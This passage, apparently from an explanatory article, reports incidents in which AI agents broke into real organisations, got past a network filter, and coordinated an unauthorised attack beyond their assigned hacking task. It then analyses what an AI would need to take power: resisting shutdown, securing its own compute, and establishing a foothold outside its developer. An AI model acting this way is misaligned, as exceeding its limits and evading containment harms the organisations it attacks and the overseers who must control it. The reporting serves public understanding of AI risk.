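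Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations since April during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. The first risk in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models may take harmful actions that nobody asked for, Mint reports.

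In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of AI agents coordinated an action that their developer hadn't authorised, which weakens the objection that AI systems couldn't act together. But these agents were all taking part in the same company's test, so the attack is little evidence of whether systems built by rivals would cooperate. OpenAI had also set the agents a hacking task, and they went beyond the limits of that task.

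None of these incidents shows an AI system holding power, since criminals also break into networks without governing anyone. To hold power, an AI system would have to keep running after its developer tried to stop it, secure its own compute, and get people to do what it wanted. OpenAI moved to contain its agents, and there are no reports that the agents kept money, computers or copies of themselves elsewhere. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Agents that wanted a foothold outside the company would have had a week to establish one.
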